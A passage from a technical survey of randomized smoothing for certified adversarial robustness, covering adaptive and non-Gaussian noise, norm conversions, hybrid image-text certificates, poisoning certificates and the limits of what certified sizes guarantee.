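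They also built a method that stays within the limits. It caps how fast the logarithm of σ can change, typically at 0.01 per unit of distance, and adds more noise to images far from their nearest neighbours in the training set. The certificate accounts for the most extreme σ possible at each distance.

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method modestly outperformed constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because certified accuracy dropped less abruptly at the sampling ceiling. It was generally worse at 0.5. Ordinary accuracy did not change significantly, and numerical problems prevented the method's use on ImageNet.

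### Certifying the choice of σ

These limits apply when σ differs between an image and its attacked version. They don't apply if σ is constant near each image and changes only further away. Suppose that every image within a distance R_σ of x gets the same σ as x, and that the usual formula gives x a size of R_c for that σ. Then the prediction is certified up to

R = min(R_σ, R_c)

Within that distance, the adaptive classifier is identical to one with a fixed σ, so the 2019 theorem covers it.

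The remaining step is to prove that σ is constant near the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) does this with a second smoothed classifier, whose labels are a few noise scales, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Running CERTIFY on this second classifier gives R_σ. Each of the two certificates gets half of the failure probability α.

Suppose the second classifier uses noise of scale 1.0 and picks σ = 0.5 for the running example with a score of 0.9. Its choice is then certified up to 1.28, so the example's certified size stays at 0.42. If the score is 0.6, the choice is certified only up to 0.25, and the final size drops to that value. An image near the border between two noise scales can therefore have a smaller certified size.

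To train the second classifier, Sun and colleagues compute each training image's size at every noise scale from only 100 noisy copies. They reward each choice of noise scale according to the size it gives, so a choice that gives nearly the largest size is penalized only slightly. They then fine-tune the main classifier on the noise scales the second one picks. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds with this method, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

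Their ImageNet results include Multiscale, an adaptive method by Jeong and Shin that picks the largest σ at which it can certify the image:

| Attack size | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Multiscale | Dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

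The paper's reported gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% are relative improvements over Multiscale at sizes 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, equal to between three and seven percentage points. At every size above zero, one of the two fixed noise scales does better than the dual method, even though the fixed versions had no fine-tuning. A fixed σ is therefore still the better choice on ImageNet when the attack size that matters is known. The dual method suits a system that must handle both small and large attack sizes, since it certifies only one to four percentage points fewer images than σ = 0.5 at sizes up to 1.5 and still certifies 17% of images at 2.0.

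Under the same theorem, each noise scale can have its own base classifier. Sun and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with separately trained networks for σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, and better networks improved the combined result. Using separate classifiers may be more promising, because a network trained for one noise scale rarely does best at another.

### Spending one noise budget in several steps

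The masking method of Lyu and colleagues avoids the problem differently. It keeps the total amount of noise the same for every image, and adapts what the classifier does with it. Their rule for combining two noisy looks at an image extends to any number, and each look may depend on what the earlier ones revealed. With the combined noise scale, the 2019 formula becomes

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2 · √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …))

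Making later noisy copies of an image depend on earlier ones does not change the certified size. Several copies with independent noise, averaged with the best weights, contain exactly as much noise as one copy at the combined scale. The method is safe because every decision about the image uses a noisy copy, and the proof accounts for that copy's noise. This argument does not apply to Alfarra and colleagues' search because it starts from the clean image.

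With a total budget of σ = 0.5, if the first look uses σ₁ = 1.0, the second can use σ₂ = 1/√(4 − 1) ≈ 0.58. If the mask from the first look keeps a quarter of the pixels, an attacker who may change every pixel by a limited amount has only a quarter as many pixels to change, and the noise in the second look can be halved to 0.29. This reduction applies only to attacks measured in the ℓ∞ norm, because an ℓ2 attacker could concentrate the whole perturbation on the remaining pixels.

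The gains depend on how much of the image is irrelevant. The largest gain, 15 points in ordinary accuracy, came on a version of CIFAR-10 that Lyu and colleagues designed to test adaptivity. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise a feature in a known part of the face, accuracy rose by up to 7.7 points. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy stayed the same and certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points.

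*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, the diffusion version of this idea, had similarly small gains on ImageNet. On 250 images, it matched or slightly exceeded the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' method when each prediction was a vote among five denoised copies.

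## How does the size change when perturbations are measured differently?

The running example's certified size of 0.53 is an ℓ2 size. It also implies sizes in the other two norms, because any perturbation v of d pixel values satisfies

‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ and ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞

The inequality ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ holds because squaring the sum of the absolute changes gives the sum of their squares plus terms that can't be negative. The inequality ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞ holds because none of the d squared changes exceeds ‖v‖∞², so their sum is at most d · ‖v‖∞². A prediction certified for ℓ2 perturbations of size R is therefore also certified for ℓ1 perturbations of size R and ℓ∞ perturbations of size R/√d.

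| Norm | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ℓ2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0096, or 2.4/255 | 0.0014, or 0.35/255 |

The last entry guarantees nothing for ordinary image files. They store brightness in steps of 1/255, so any altered file differs from the original by at least one step somewhere, which is more than the entry allows. Certifying a one-step change to every value of an ImageNet picture takes an ℓ2 size of 388/255 ≈ 1.52. The certificate behind the last entry does still guarantee the prediction when a single pixel value changes by up to 135 steps.

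With Gaussian noise and only two scores, neither conversion can be improved. An ℓ1 attacker can put the whole change on one pixel value, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by the same amount. In both cases the inequality between the norms becomes an equality, and the half-space counterexample works in any direction, including these. Certifying a larger size requires different noise or more information than the two scores.

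### Laplace noise against ℓ1 attacks

For Laplace noise of scale b, PixelDP's formula gives the running example an ℓ1 size of (b/2) · ln(p_A/p_B) ≈ 1.04b. Its proof uses the fact that an attack of size r changes any probability by a factor of at most e^(r/b), and applies that factor to the leader's score. When the leader's score is high, it is better to apply the factor to everything else. The other labels have a total score of 1 − p_A, which can rise to at most e^(r/b) · (1 − p_A), while the strongest rival can reach at most e^(r/b) · p_B. The leader stays ahead if these two limits add up to less than 1, which means

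r < −b · ln(1 − p_A + p_B)

Teng and colleagues' 2019 formula takes the larger of this size and PixelDP's. For the running example it gives 1.20b.

Their formula is tight if p_B = 1 − p_A, or if p_A is at most one half. Otherwise the two scores can prove slightly more. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* shows that when only the top score is known, the tight ℓ1 size is F⁻¹(p_A), where F is the distribution function of the noise on one pixel value. Repeating the half-space argument with both scores gives ½ · (F⁻¹(p_A) − F⁻¹(p_B)). For Laplace noise and p_A above one half, this is

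(b/2) · ln( 1 / (4 · (1 − p_A) · p_B) )

or 1.26b for the running example.

Lin and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for both published formulas. At an ℓ1 size of 0.5, certified accuracy was 55.7% with the PixelDP formula and 60.4% with the formula from Teng and colleagues. At 2.0, the figures were 17.0% and 16.3%. Teng and colleagues' formula never gives a smaller size than PixelDP's for the same scores, so its lower accuracy at 2.0 must come from differences in the networks, the noise or the sampling.

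### Uniform noise

Uniform noise picks each pixel's change at random between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. An attack moves the cube, and the part that no longer overlaps the original is at most ‖v‖₁/2λ of its volume. No score can change by more than that fraction, so the certified ℓ1 size is

λ · (p_A − p_B)

Lee and colleagues introduced the underlying bound in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). The table compares ℓ1 sizes for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 (b ≈ 0.354 and λ ≈ 0.866).

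| Noise and formula | Running example (0.8, 0.1) | Confident input (0.99, 0.005) | Third image (0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, PixelDP | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Laplace, Teng and colleagues | 0.43 | 1.48 | 0.16 |
| Laplace, tight for both scores | 0.45 | 1.51 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 0.53 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| Uniform | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.26 |

Uniform noise gives the largest certified size on the two less certain images and the smallest on the confident one, because the size it certifies can never exceed λ. But a real network's scores depend on the noise, and λ can be raised. In the experiments of *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, where the best noise scale was chosen for each attack size, uniform noise beat Laplace noise throughout. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 55% with uniform noise and 48% with Laplace noise at an ℓ1 size of 0.5, and 25% and 14% at 4.0.

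That paper also explains why cube-shaped noise works well against ℓ1 attacks. For inputs whose top score is barely above one half, the best noise has the shape of a "Wulff crystal", the form a crystal takes when it minimises its surface energy. This shape is a cube for ℓ1 attacks and a ball for ℓ2 attacks.

### An exact version with no sampling

In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) eliminate the sampling error. They cut the range from 0 to 1 at a random point s and replace a pixel value with the midpoint of the piece it falls in, instead of adding noise to it. When λ is at least one half, s is uniform between 0 and 2λ. If s is above 1, there is no cut and the value becomes 0.5.

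Changing a pixel value by δ matters only if s lands between the old value and the new one, which has probability |δ|/2λ. Adding these probabilities over all the pixels gives ‖v‖₁/2λ again, so the size formula is unchanged. The addition is valid even if the cuts for different pixels depend on each other, so all the cuts can be computed from one random number by adding a fixed offset for each pixel and wrapping around at 2λ.

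On 8-bit images that number needs only about 2λ × 255 different values. For λ = 0.866 this is 441, so running the network 441 times gives every score exactly, with no failure probability α. The third image, on which CERTIFY almost always abstains, gets its full certified size of 0.26. The guarantee covers only attacked images that also use the 256 brightness levels, as every ordinary 8-bit file does.

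This shortcut doesn't work with ordinary uniform noise. Suppose a base classifier uses only the difference between two pixel values. Adding the same noise to both leaves that difference unchanged, so the noise gives no protection.

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 36% of images at an ℓ1 size of 4, compared with 27% for sampled uniform noise. At their largest noise level, certifying an image took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds for sampled noise.

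### Covering two norms at once

Uniform noise is a poor choice for the other norms. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that uniform noise cannot certify an ℓ2 size above 2λ/√d, whatever the scores. With λ = 0.866 on CIFAR-10, this limit is 0.03.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) run a Gaussian and a uniform smoothed classifier on the same image. If the two labels agree, the method reports the larger certified size in each norm. If one classifier abstains, the method uses the other's result, and if the labels conflict, the method abstains. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average ℓ1 size from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the average ℓ2 size at 0.742.

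The guarantee can fail when only one classifier abstains. Suppose both classifiers say "cat", with ℓ1 sizes of 1.0 for uniform noise and 0.5 for Gaussian noise. An attack of size 0.9 could bring the uniform classifier close enough to a tie that it abstains, while the Gaussian one switches to "dog". The combined system would then answer "dog", even though the attack is smaller than its reported size of 1.0. Abstaining whenever either classifier abstains would prevent this but leave more inputs unanswered.

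### Can other noise do better against ℓ∞ attacks?

The division by √d comes from Gaussian noise, so a different distribution might avoid it. Kumar and colleagues showed that a large family cannot. They assume that every pixel's noise is independent, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution and standard deviation σ. If p_A is at least one half, the ℓ∞ size is then at most

(σ / (2√2 · √d)) · ( 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B )

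The proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the pixel values. Adding c to every value moves the sum by d·c. The independent noise terms partly cancel, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. Relative to the noise, the shift in the sum is therefore √d times larger than the shift in a single pixel.

For the running example, the limit is 1.91σ/√d, or 1.8 times the size that Gaussian noise certifies. At ImageNet's resolution with σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.63/255, still less than one brightness step. Kumar and colleagues also give a limit for a narrower family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. This second limit stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian size even as the scores approach 1 and 0.

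Both limits hold σ fixed. With the running example's scores, certifying an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 on ImageNet would take σ ≈ 11.5, which is more than eleven times the range from black to white. Larger images can tolerate more noise, though. If we replace each pixel with a block of four identical ones, a classifier that averages each block can tolerate twice the σ. The ℓ2 size and √d both double, so the ℓ∞ size stays the same. In practice, however, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) observes that certified ℓ2 sizes do not increase on datasets with larger images. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so resolution is not the only difference.

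*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* has the broadest result, covering every smoothing scheme, including those whose noise varies with the input. It replaces the fixed σ with a condition on accuracy: for any two images at least 1 apart in the chosen norm, some base classifier's average score must differ between them by a fixed amount. Then a score that is a fixed distance above one half can certify an ℓ∞ size of at most a constant divided by √d.

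The paper calls this a very mild assumption. For the ℓ∞ norm it seems fairly strong to me, because two photographs are 1 apart if a single pixel value is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and a useful classifier doesn't need to distinguish two such photographs. In the enlarged image example, the condition eventually fails while classification still works.

Two other results give lower bounds on the noise itself. According to the same paper, Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under mild conditions, noise that certifies robustness in any ℓp norm with p > 2 must be large in each pixel. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calculates the least noise that can satisfy a definition of robustness based on Rényi divergence. Gaussian noise comes within a factor of order √(log d) of that minimum for both ℓ2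 and ℓ∞. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* argues that this definition is non-standard and that the result implies nothing about ordinary certified sizes.

A clear way around these limits is to use more than the scores under a single noise distribution. One such method computes many further statistics of the base classifier, but takes about 100 times as long. Lyu and colleagues mask irrelevant pixels, which also helps because it reduces the number of values an attacker can change.

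### When there is no formula for the size

For many kinds of noise we can't solve for the size directly, but we can still find the worst-case score at a trial size r and then use bisection:

1. Take an attack of size r in the worst direction, which symmetry often identifies.
2. Compare the two noise densities at every point, and give label A the points where the density around x + v is lowest relative to the density around x. Stop when the region has probability p_A at x.
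3. Compute the region's probability at x + v. This is A's worst-case score.
4. If the score is still high enough, try a larger r. Otherwise try a smaller one.

*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the worst-case score for Laplace noise and ℓ1 attacks. For p_A above one half, it is

- 1 − e^(r/b) · (1 − p_A), if p_A ≥ 1 − ½ · e^(−r/b)
- e^(−r/b) / (4 · (1 − p_A)), otherwise

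With p_A = 0.8, and requiring the score to stay above one half, the search goes as follows:

| Trial size | Worst-case score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5b | 0.670 | pass |
| 1.0b | 0.460 | fail |
| 0.75b | 0.577 | pass |
| 0.875b | 0.520 | pass |
| 0.9375b | 0.490 | fail |

The calculation converges to 0.916b, which matches F⁻¹(0.8). It depends on the image only through p_A, so *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* runs it once for a list of sizes and stores the score each size requires. Certifying an image then takes a single look-up.

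The same steps work for data without a notion of length, such as words or yes-or-no answers. The size is then the number of entries an attacker may change (the ℓ0 norm). Suppose a classifier reads a questionnaire, the noise flips each answer with probability 0.4, and p_A = 0.8. If an attacker changes one answer, the noisy copies fall into two groups. Copies that keep the original answer have probability 0.6 before the attack and 0.4 after it, and the others have 0.4 before and 0.6 after. In the worst case, label A gets all of the first group and half of the second. Its score is then 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 before the attack and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 after it. For two, three, four and five changed answers, the worst-case score is 0.60, 0.58, 0.504 and 0.494. The certified size is four, the largest number of changes that keeps the score above 0.5.

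### Images and text together

Some classifiers take both kinds of input. Suppose the questionnaire comes with a medical scan, the scan gets Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, and the joint top score is 0.8. If an attacker changes only one input, the certified size is 0.42 in ℓ2 for the scan and four for the questionnaire. These sizes don't both hold if the attacker changes the two inputs at once, because the combined change can lower the top score further than either change alone.

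Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derived the joint worst case. The density ratios of the two parts multiply, so label A's worst region has a flat boundary in the image whose position depends on the noisy text. One search finds the boundary that gives the region probability p_A, and a formula then gives its probability after the attack. Applied to the scan and questionnaire, the method gives these pairs, rounded down:

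| Answers changed | Certified ℓ2 size for the scan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | none |

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of images and text as safe or unsafe. They collected 400 image-text pairs that are harmful together but harmless separately. The attacker alters the image and adds tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of the text. On the 100 pairs that at least one method could certify, the average certified size of the image change was 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for an image-only certificate. The average certified number of added tokens was 3.07, compared with 3.26 for a text-only certificate.

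These sizes are large because the filter flags a pair when its unsafe score exceeds just 0.000046, so even a score of one half gives an image size of 3.9σ. The same threshold also blocks a harmless pair if the model labels more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies unsafe. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average certified number fell to 0.33, from 1.02 for text alone.

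### Inputs confined to a feasible set

An attacked image must still have pixel values between 0 and 1, so some perturbations are impossible. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* excludes them, which gives larger certified ℓ1 sizes with the same classifier and noise.

A certificate can be false if the system restricts which noisy copies it counts. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, from September 2026, studies systems that discard noisy copies that fail some check and count votes only among the rest. If nine in ten copies fail and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes, that label's probability over all the noise is 0.09, and the half-space proof applies to this probability rather than to the 90%.

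A counterexample with one input value and σ = 1 shows that the usual formula can give too large a size when the system discards some noisy copies. The system keeps only noisy values below −1, which it labels 0, and above 1, which it labels 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the votes from the kept copies, so the formula gives a size of 0.19. But the label changes at zero, which is 0.1 away. If we count the discarded copies in the total, the scores are 0.184 and 0.136, and the formula gives exactly 0.1.

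The usual formula remains valid if the set of accepted copies is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The formula therefore still holds for a filter that keeps only copies whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1, but it may fail for one that keeps only confident predictions, as in the counterexample.

### Several budgets, and a region instead of a number

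Rose and Oprea's October 2026 framework for backdoor attacks sets four limits on the attacker: the number of altered training examples, the largest change to each one's features, the largest change to its label, and the largest change to the test image. The certificate is the set of all combinations of these limits under which the prediction stays unchanged.

The defence trains many classifiers, each on a small random sample of the training data with noise added. If a sample contains s altered examples, each moved by at most e, and the test image moves by at most t, the total shift is at most √(s·e² + t²). We can bound the change in the scores for each s, then average these bounds, weighting each by the probability of drawing s altered examples.

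Suppose each classifier trains on 100 draws from 10,000 examples, with σ = 0.5 and the running example's scores. The attacker alters 100 examples but no labels. Using total variation distance, the simplest of the measures their framework allows, the prediction is safe if the average bound is below half the score difference, or 0.35:

| Largest change to each altered example | Certified change to the test image |
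|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | none |

A tighter measure of the perturbation would enlarge the certified region. In Rose and Oprea's experiments on handwritten 1s and 7s, the attacker could change each altered training example and the test image by up to 1. More than 45% of test images were certified when the attacker altered 2% of the training data, while an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set certified almost none beyond 0.5%. Limiting the change to each example made a difference only when the limit was small. On the full set of digits, allowing changes of up to 2 gave almost the same result as allowing unlimited changes.

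## What does a certified size leave unsaid?

We can't tell from a certified size R(x) how much larger the true distance r(x) is. We also can't tell whether the label is correct, or whether somebody altered the image before the classifier received it.

### From no gap to an infinite one

As shown earlier, R(x) equals r(x) when a flat boundary separates two labels. Cohen and colleagues also construct the opposite extreme, where the label never changes but the certified size is as small as we like.

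Take an input with a single value, x = 0, and noise with σ = 1. The base classifier returns label B between −t and t, and label A everywhere else. A's score at x is the probability that the noise lands outside the band, which is 2Φ(−t). To get a certified size of 0.1, we need this score to equal Φ(0.1) ≈ 0.54, so

t = −Φ⁻¹(½ · Φ(0.1)) ≈ 0.61

B's score at x is then 0.46, which is its highest anywhere because x is at the centre of the band. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A for every input, including x, where the base classifier returns B. This makes the true distance infinite. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number shrinks the certified size further, but the true distance remains infinite.

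### What attacks show about the gap

For a trained network, we can estimate the gap by attacking the smoothed classifier, since a successful attack gives an upper bound on the true distance. Suppose an attack v of size 0.90 succeeds on the running example, whose certified size is 0.53. The true distance is then between 0.53 and 0.90. We can often narrow this range by testing points on the line from x to x + v. If the label has changed at a distance of 0.72, the upper bound drops to 0.72. We estimate each label from noisy copies, so the upper bound also has a small probability of being wrong.

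Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using only images that it classified correctly and certified at some size R. A gradient-based attack changed the label for 17% of these images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R. So for about half of the images, the certified size is at least half the true distance to a label change. For the other 47%, either no perturbation within 2R changes the label or the attack failed to find one.

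Some of the gap comes from the procedure rather than the theorem. In the running example, CERTIFY reports 0.41, although 0.53 can be proved from the two scores. An attack 1.5 times the reported size is therefore only 16% larger than the provable size.

### Using the slope of the score

No proof can certify more than R from two scores and σ, so a larger certificate requires more information about the base classifier, such as the slope of the smoothed score at x. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* credits Mohapatra and colleagues with introducing such higher-order information in 2020.

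The slope helps because the worst-case half-space makes A's score fall as steeply as possible. If we know that the score is level at x, a half-space can't be the base classifier. The worst remaining case gives A a band centred on x, so that A loses on one side what it gains on the other when x first starts to move. Suppose this band has half-width u. Then A's score at x is 2Φ(u/σ) − 1, and after an attack of size L it is

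Φ((u + L)/σ) + Φ((u − L)/σ) − 1

In the example where the true distance is infinite, the slope at x is zero by symmetry. A score of 0.54 gives u ≈ 0.74, and the expression above reaches one half at L ≈ 0.43. Knowing the slope therefore raises the certified size from 0.10 to 0.43. If we use only the top score, with p_A = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, a slope of zero would raise the size from 0.42 to 0.63. Zero is the most favourable slope, so this is the largest increase that knowing the slope can give for that score.

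The slope is hard to estimate for an image because it has one component for every pixel value. With 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture and p_A = 0.8, the error in a plain average is about four times as large as the steepest possible slope. Getting any benefit from the slope requires more careful estimators.

Scores under a second noise scale can also rule out the half-space. In the band example, a half-space with the same score at σ = 1 would give A a score of 0.58 at σ = 0.5, but the band gives A only 0.22. A proof that uses both scores therefore has to cover fewer base classifiers.

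### Using certified neighbours

Every point less than R(x′) from a neighbour x′ has the same label as x′. If x and x′ have the same label and their certified regions overlap, we can join the regions. But with Gaussian noise, one neighbour can never enlarge the ball around x, because the certified size changes by at most the distance the input moves. A neighbour 0.3 from the running example therefore has a certified size of at most 0.83. On the opposite side of x, the neighbour's region extends at most 0.53 from x, no farther than the original region.

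Several neighbours in different directions can do better. In the band example, three neighbours on the right give these regions:

| Input | A's score | Certified size | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.540 | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.544 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| 0.35 | 0.564 | 0.16 | 0.19 to 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.629 | 0.33 | 0.37 to 1.03 |

The regions overlap, and the same argument applies to three more neighbours on the left. Six extra certificates therefore raise the certified size at x from 0.10 to 1.03. This is much harder for an image, because its neighbours have to cover thousands of directions. Each neighbour also needs its own noisy copies and its own share of the failure probability α.

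### Variance, and a limit on the base classifier's slope

Low variance in the scores under noise reduces only the sampling error. Suppose we average raw scores over 10,000 noisy copies with α = 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.019, however much the scores vary. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance, and if the standard deviation is 0.1, its margin is about 0.006. With this bound, steadier scores bring the certified size closer to the size that the exact scores would give, but not above it.

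*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* tries to close the gap by using a limit K on the base classifier's own slope. The half-space needs a score that jumps from 1 to 0 at its boundary. If the score can change by at most K per unit of distance, the worst case is a ramp of width 1/K. Averaging over noise then gives a gentler slope than the half-space would. For scores near one half, where the benefit is greatest, the certified size grows by a factor of

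2aφ(0) / (2Φ(a) − 1), where a = 1/(2Kσ)

Here φ(0) ≈ 0.40 is the height of the bell curve at its centre. With the paper's example values, K = 4 and σ = 0.12, the size grows by about 18%.

The gain depends on K being small, and K is difficult to bound. For networks trained with noise of 0.5, the paper compares an estimate of K near the input with the product of the layers' bounds. The last column gives the resulting gain at σ = 0.12:

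| Network | Source of K | K | Largest gain in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | Local estimate | 4.8 | 13% |
| LiResNet | Product of layers | 6 | 8% |
| ResNet-110 | Local estimate | 19 | 0.8% |
| ResNet-110 | Product of layers | 9.7 billion | none |

LiResNet is designed to have a limited slope, whereas ResNet-110 is an ordinary network. The local estimates come from a gradient search that can miss the steepest slope, so they can't support a guarantee. The product can support one, but it is useful only for LiResNet. Even if the local estimate for ResNet-110 is accurate, it explains almost none of the gap between certified and measured robustness.

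In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, LiResNet's accuracy under attack is closer to the adjusted certified-accuracy curve than to the standard one. The paper describes the adjusted curve as an approximation that helps explain the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The attack was fairly weak because it did not target the smoothed classifier directly. A stronger attack might have narrowed the gap by lowering the accuracy under attack.

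The paper's other contribution is a valid way to reduce sampling error when there are many labels. Bounding all 1,000 ImageNet labels separately gives each bound a failure probability of α/1,000. The paper instead uses a small first sample to group the unlikely labels. This typically leaves three to five groups, so each bound can use a failure probability of at least α/5. For scores of 0.8 and 0.1 and 10,000 copies, grouping increases the certified size by about 2%.

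Dhar and colleagues report that a new architecture raised certified accuracy by up to 7.3% on chest X-rays and accuracy under attack by up to 3.1% on photographs of skin lesions. Their certificate divides the gap between the top two average outputs by 4, because they take the whole network's slope to be at most 2. They prove that limit for each block and extend it to any stack of blocks, but the extension doesn't hold in general, since two blocks that each double a distance can together quadruple it. Ten such blocks could have a slope of 1,024, which would make the divisor 2,048. Unless the blocks are restricted further, the reported certified accuracies are unproven.

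### A stable label can be wrong

No formula for the certified size uses the image's true label. If the smoothed classifier labels a stop sign "yield sign" with a top score of 0.8 and a runner-up score of 0.1, the certified size is still 0.53, and no attack smaller than that can change the label, even to the correct one.

Wrong labels of this kind are common. When Cohen and colleagues tested PREDICT on ImageNet, 30% of the images got a wrong label even with 10,000 noisy copies each. More copies would not have corrected those errors, because PREDICT had correctly identified the smoothed classifier's answer.

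A classifier that returns the same label for every image can still have large certified sizes, and trained networks can come close to this. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. With σ = 0.5, accuracy was 98% on one of the ten classes and zero on more than three quarters of them. They also trained networks with the same noise that they used for smoothing:

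| σ | Mean size, correct predictions | Mean size, all images | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.0 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The third column counts wrong predictions as zero. Dividing it by the second gives the overall accuracy, which falls from about 82% to 18%. Someone who saw only the sizes of the correct predictions would conclude that the last network was the most robust, even though it misclassifies almost every image of one class.

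The share of certified predictions that are correct on a test set is an ordinary statistical estimate, and it may not hold for images from another source or images an attacker has chosen.

### Two certified regions cannot overlap if their labels differ

Suppose that the classifier receives an image x′ and that the clean original was x. If the two have different labels, then

‖x − x′‖ ≥ R(x) + R(x′)

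To prove this, assume that the distance is smaller than the sum. Then some point on the straight line between the two images is less than R(x) from x and less than R(x′) from x′. The first certificate gives this point the label of x, and the second gives it the label of x′. It can't have both, so the assumption was false.

The argument works for any norm, as long as both sizes use the same norm and both images go through the same smoothed classifier. If the sizes come from sampling, each certificate may be wrong with probability α, so the inequality fails with probability at most 2α.

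Let x be the running example, a stop sign with a certified size of 0.53, and suppose that the received image has the label "yield sign" and a size of 0.40:

```
 x                          |                    x′
 |<--------- 0.53 --------->|<------ 0.40 ------>|
         "stop sign"        |     "yield sign"
```

The attacker must have moved the image by at least 0.93. An attacker who can move this image by at most 0.60 may be able to change its label, but the altered image can have a certified size of at most 0.07. A system that rejects images with a certified size below 0.10 would catch every such attack. For this image, the filter extends the protection from 0.53 to 0.63.

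The system usually has no access to the clean image, so it can't compute R(x). Setting R(x) to zero gives the weaker guarantee that a system relies on when it acts only on certified predictions. If the received image has a certified size of 0.40, an alteration smaller than 0.40 didn't change its label. Someone may still have altered the image.

### Why a large size does not prove that an image is clean

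Once the attacker can exceed the assumed limit, the inequality allows altered images with large sizes. For a clean image with a size of 0.53, the limits are:

| Largest change the attacker can make | Largest possible size with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 1.50 | 0.97 |

An attacker with a budget of 1.50 might therefore produce a mislabelled image with a larger certified size than the clean one, though the inequality doesn't guarantee that such an image exists. Ghiasi and colleagues showed in 2020 that attackers can produce such "spoofed" certificates with changes that are large in norm but hard to notice.

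Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022) use the certified size to measure an attack's strength in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*. When an altered image gets a wrong label, they run CERTIFY on it and record the size of the region around it that has the same wrong label. By the inequality above, an attack that moves x by a distance D has strength at most D − R(x). Their method looks for regions in which every image fools the base classifier, some containing around 10⁵⁷³ images. Images from these regions were significantly stronger against smoothed classifiers than the individual attacks used to build the regions.

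If the attacker is known to stay within the certified size, the label stays constant, which is useful information about the received image. *Position* accepts that the label stays constant in this case, so its conclusion that the only reliable information a certificate currently provides is its absence is too strong. Its argument applies in full when nobody can justify a limit on the attacker.

The paper also warns that publishing certified sizes can help an attacker, who can skip the region where no label change exists and search further out. It recommends giving sizes only to people with trusted access to the model. This could slow an outsider who sees only labels, but anyone with a copy of the model can compute the sizes.

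### Do norm-bounded sizes matter for real attacks?

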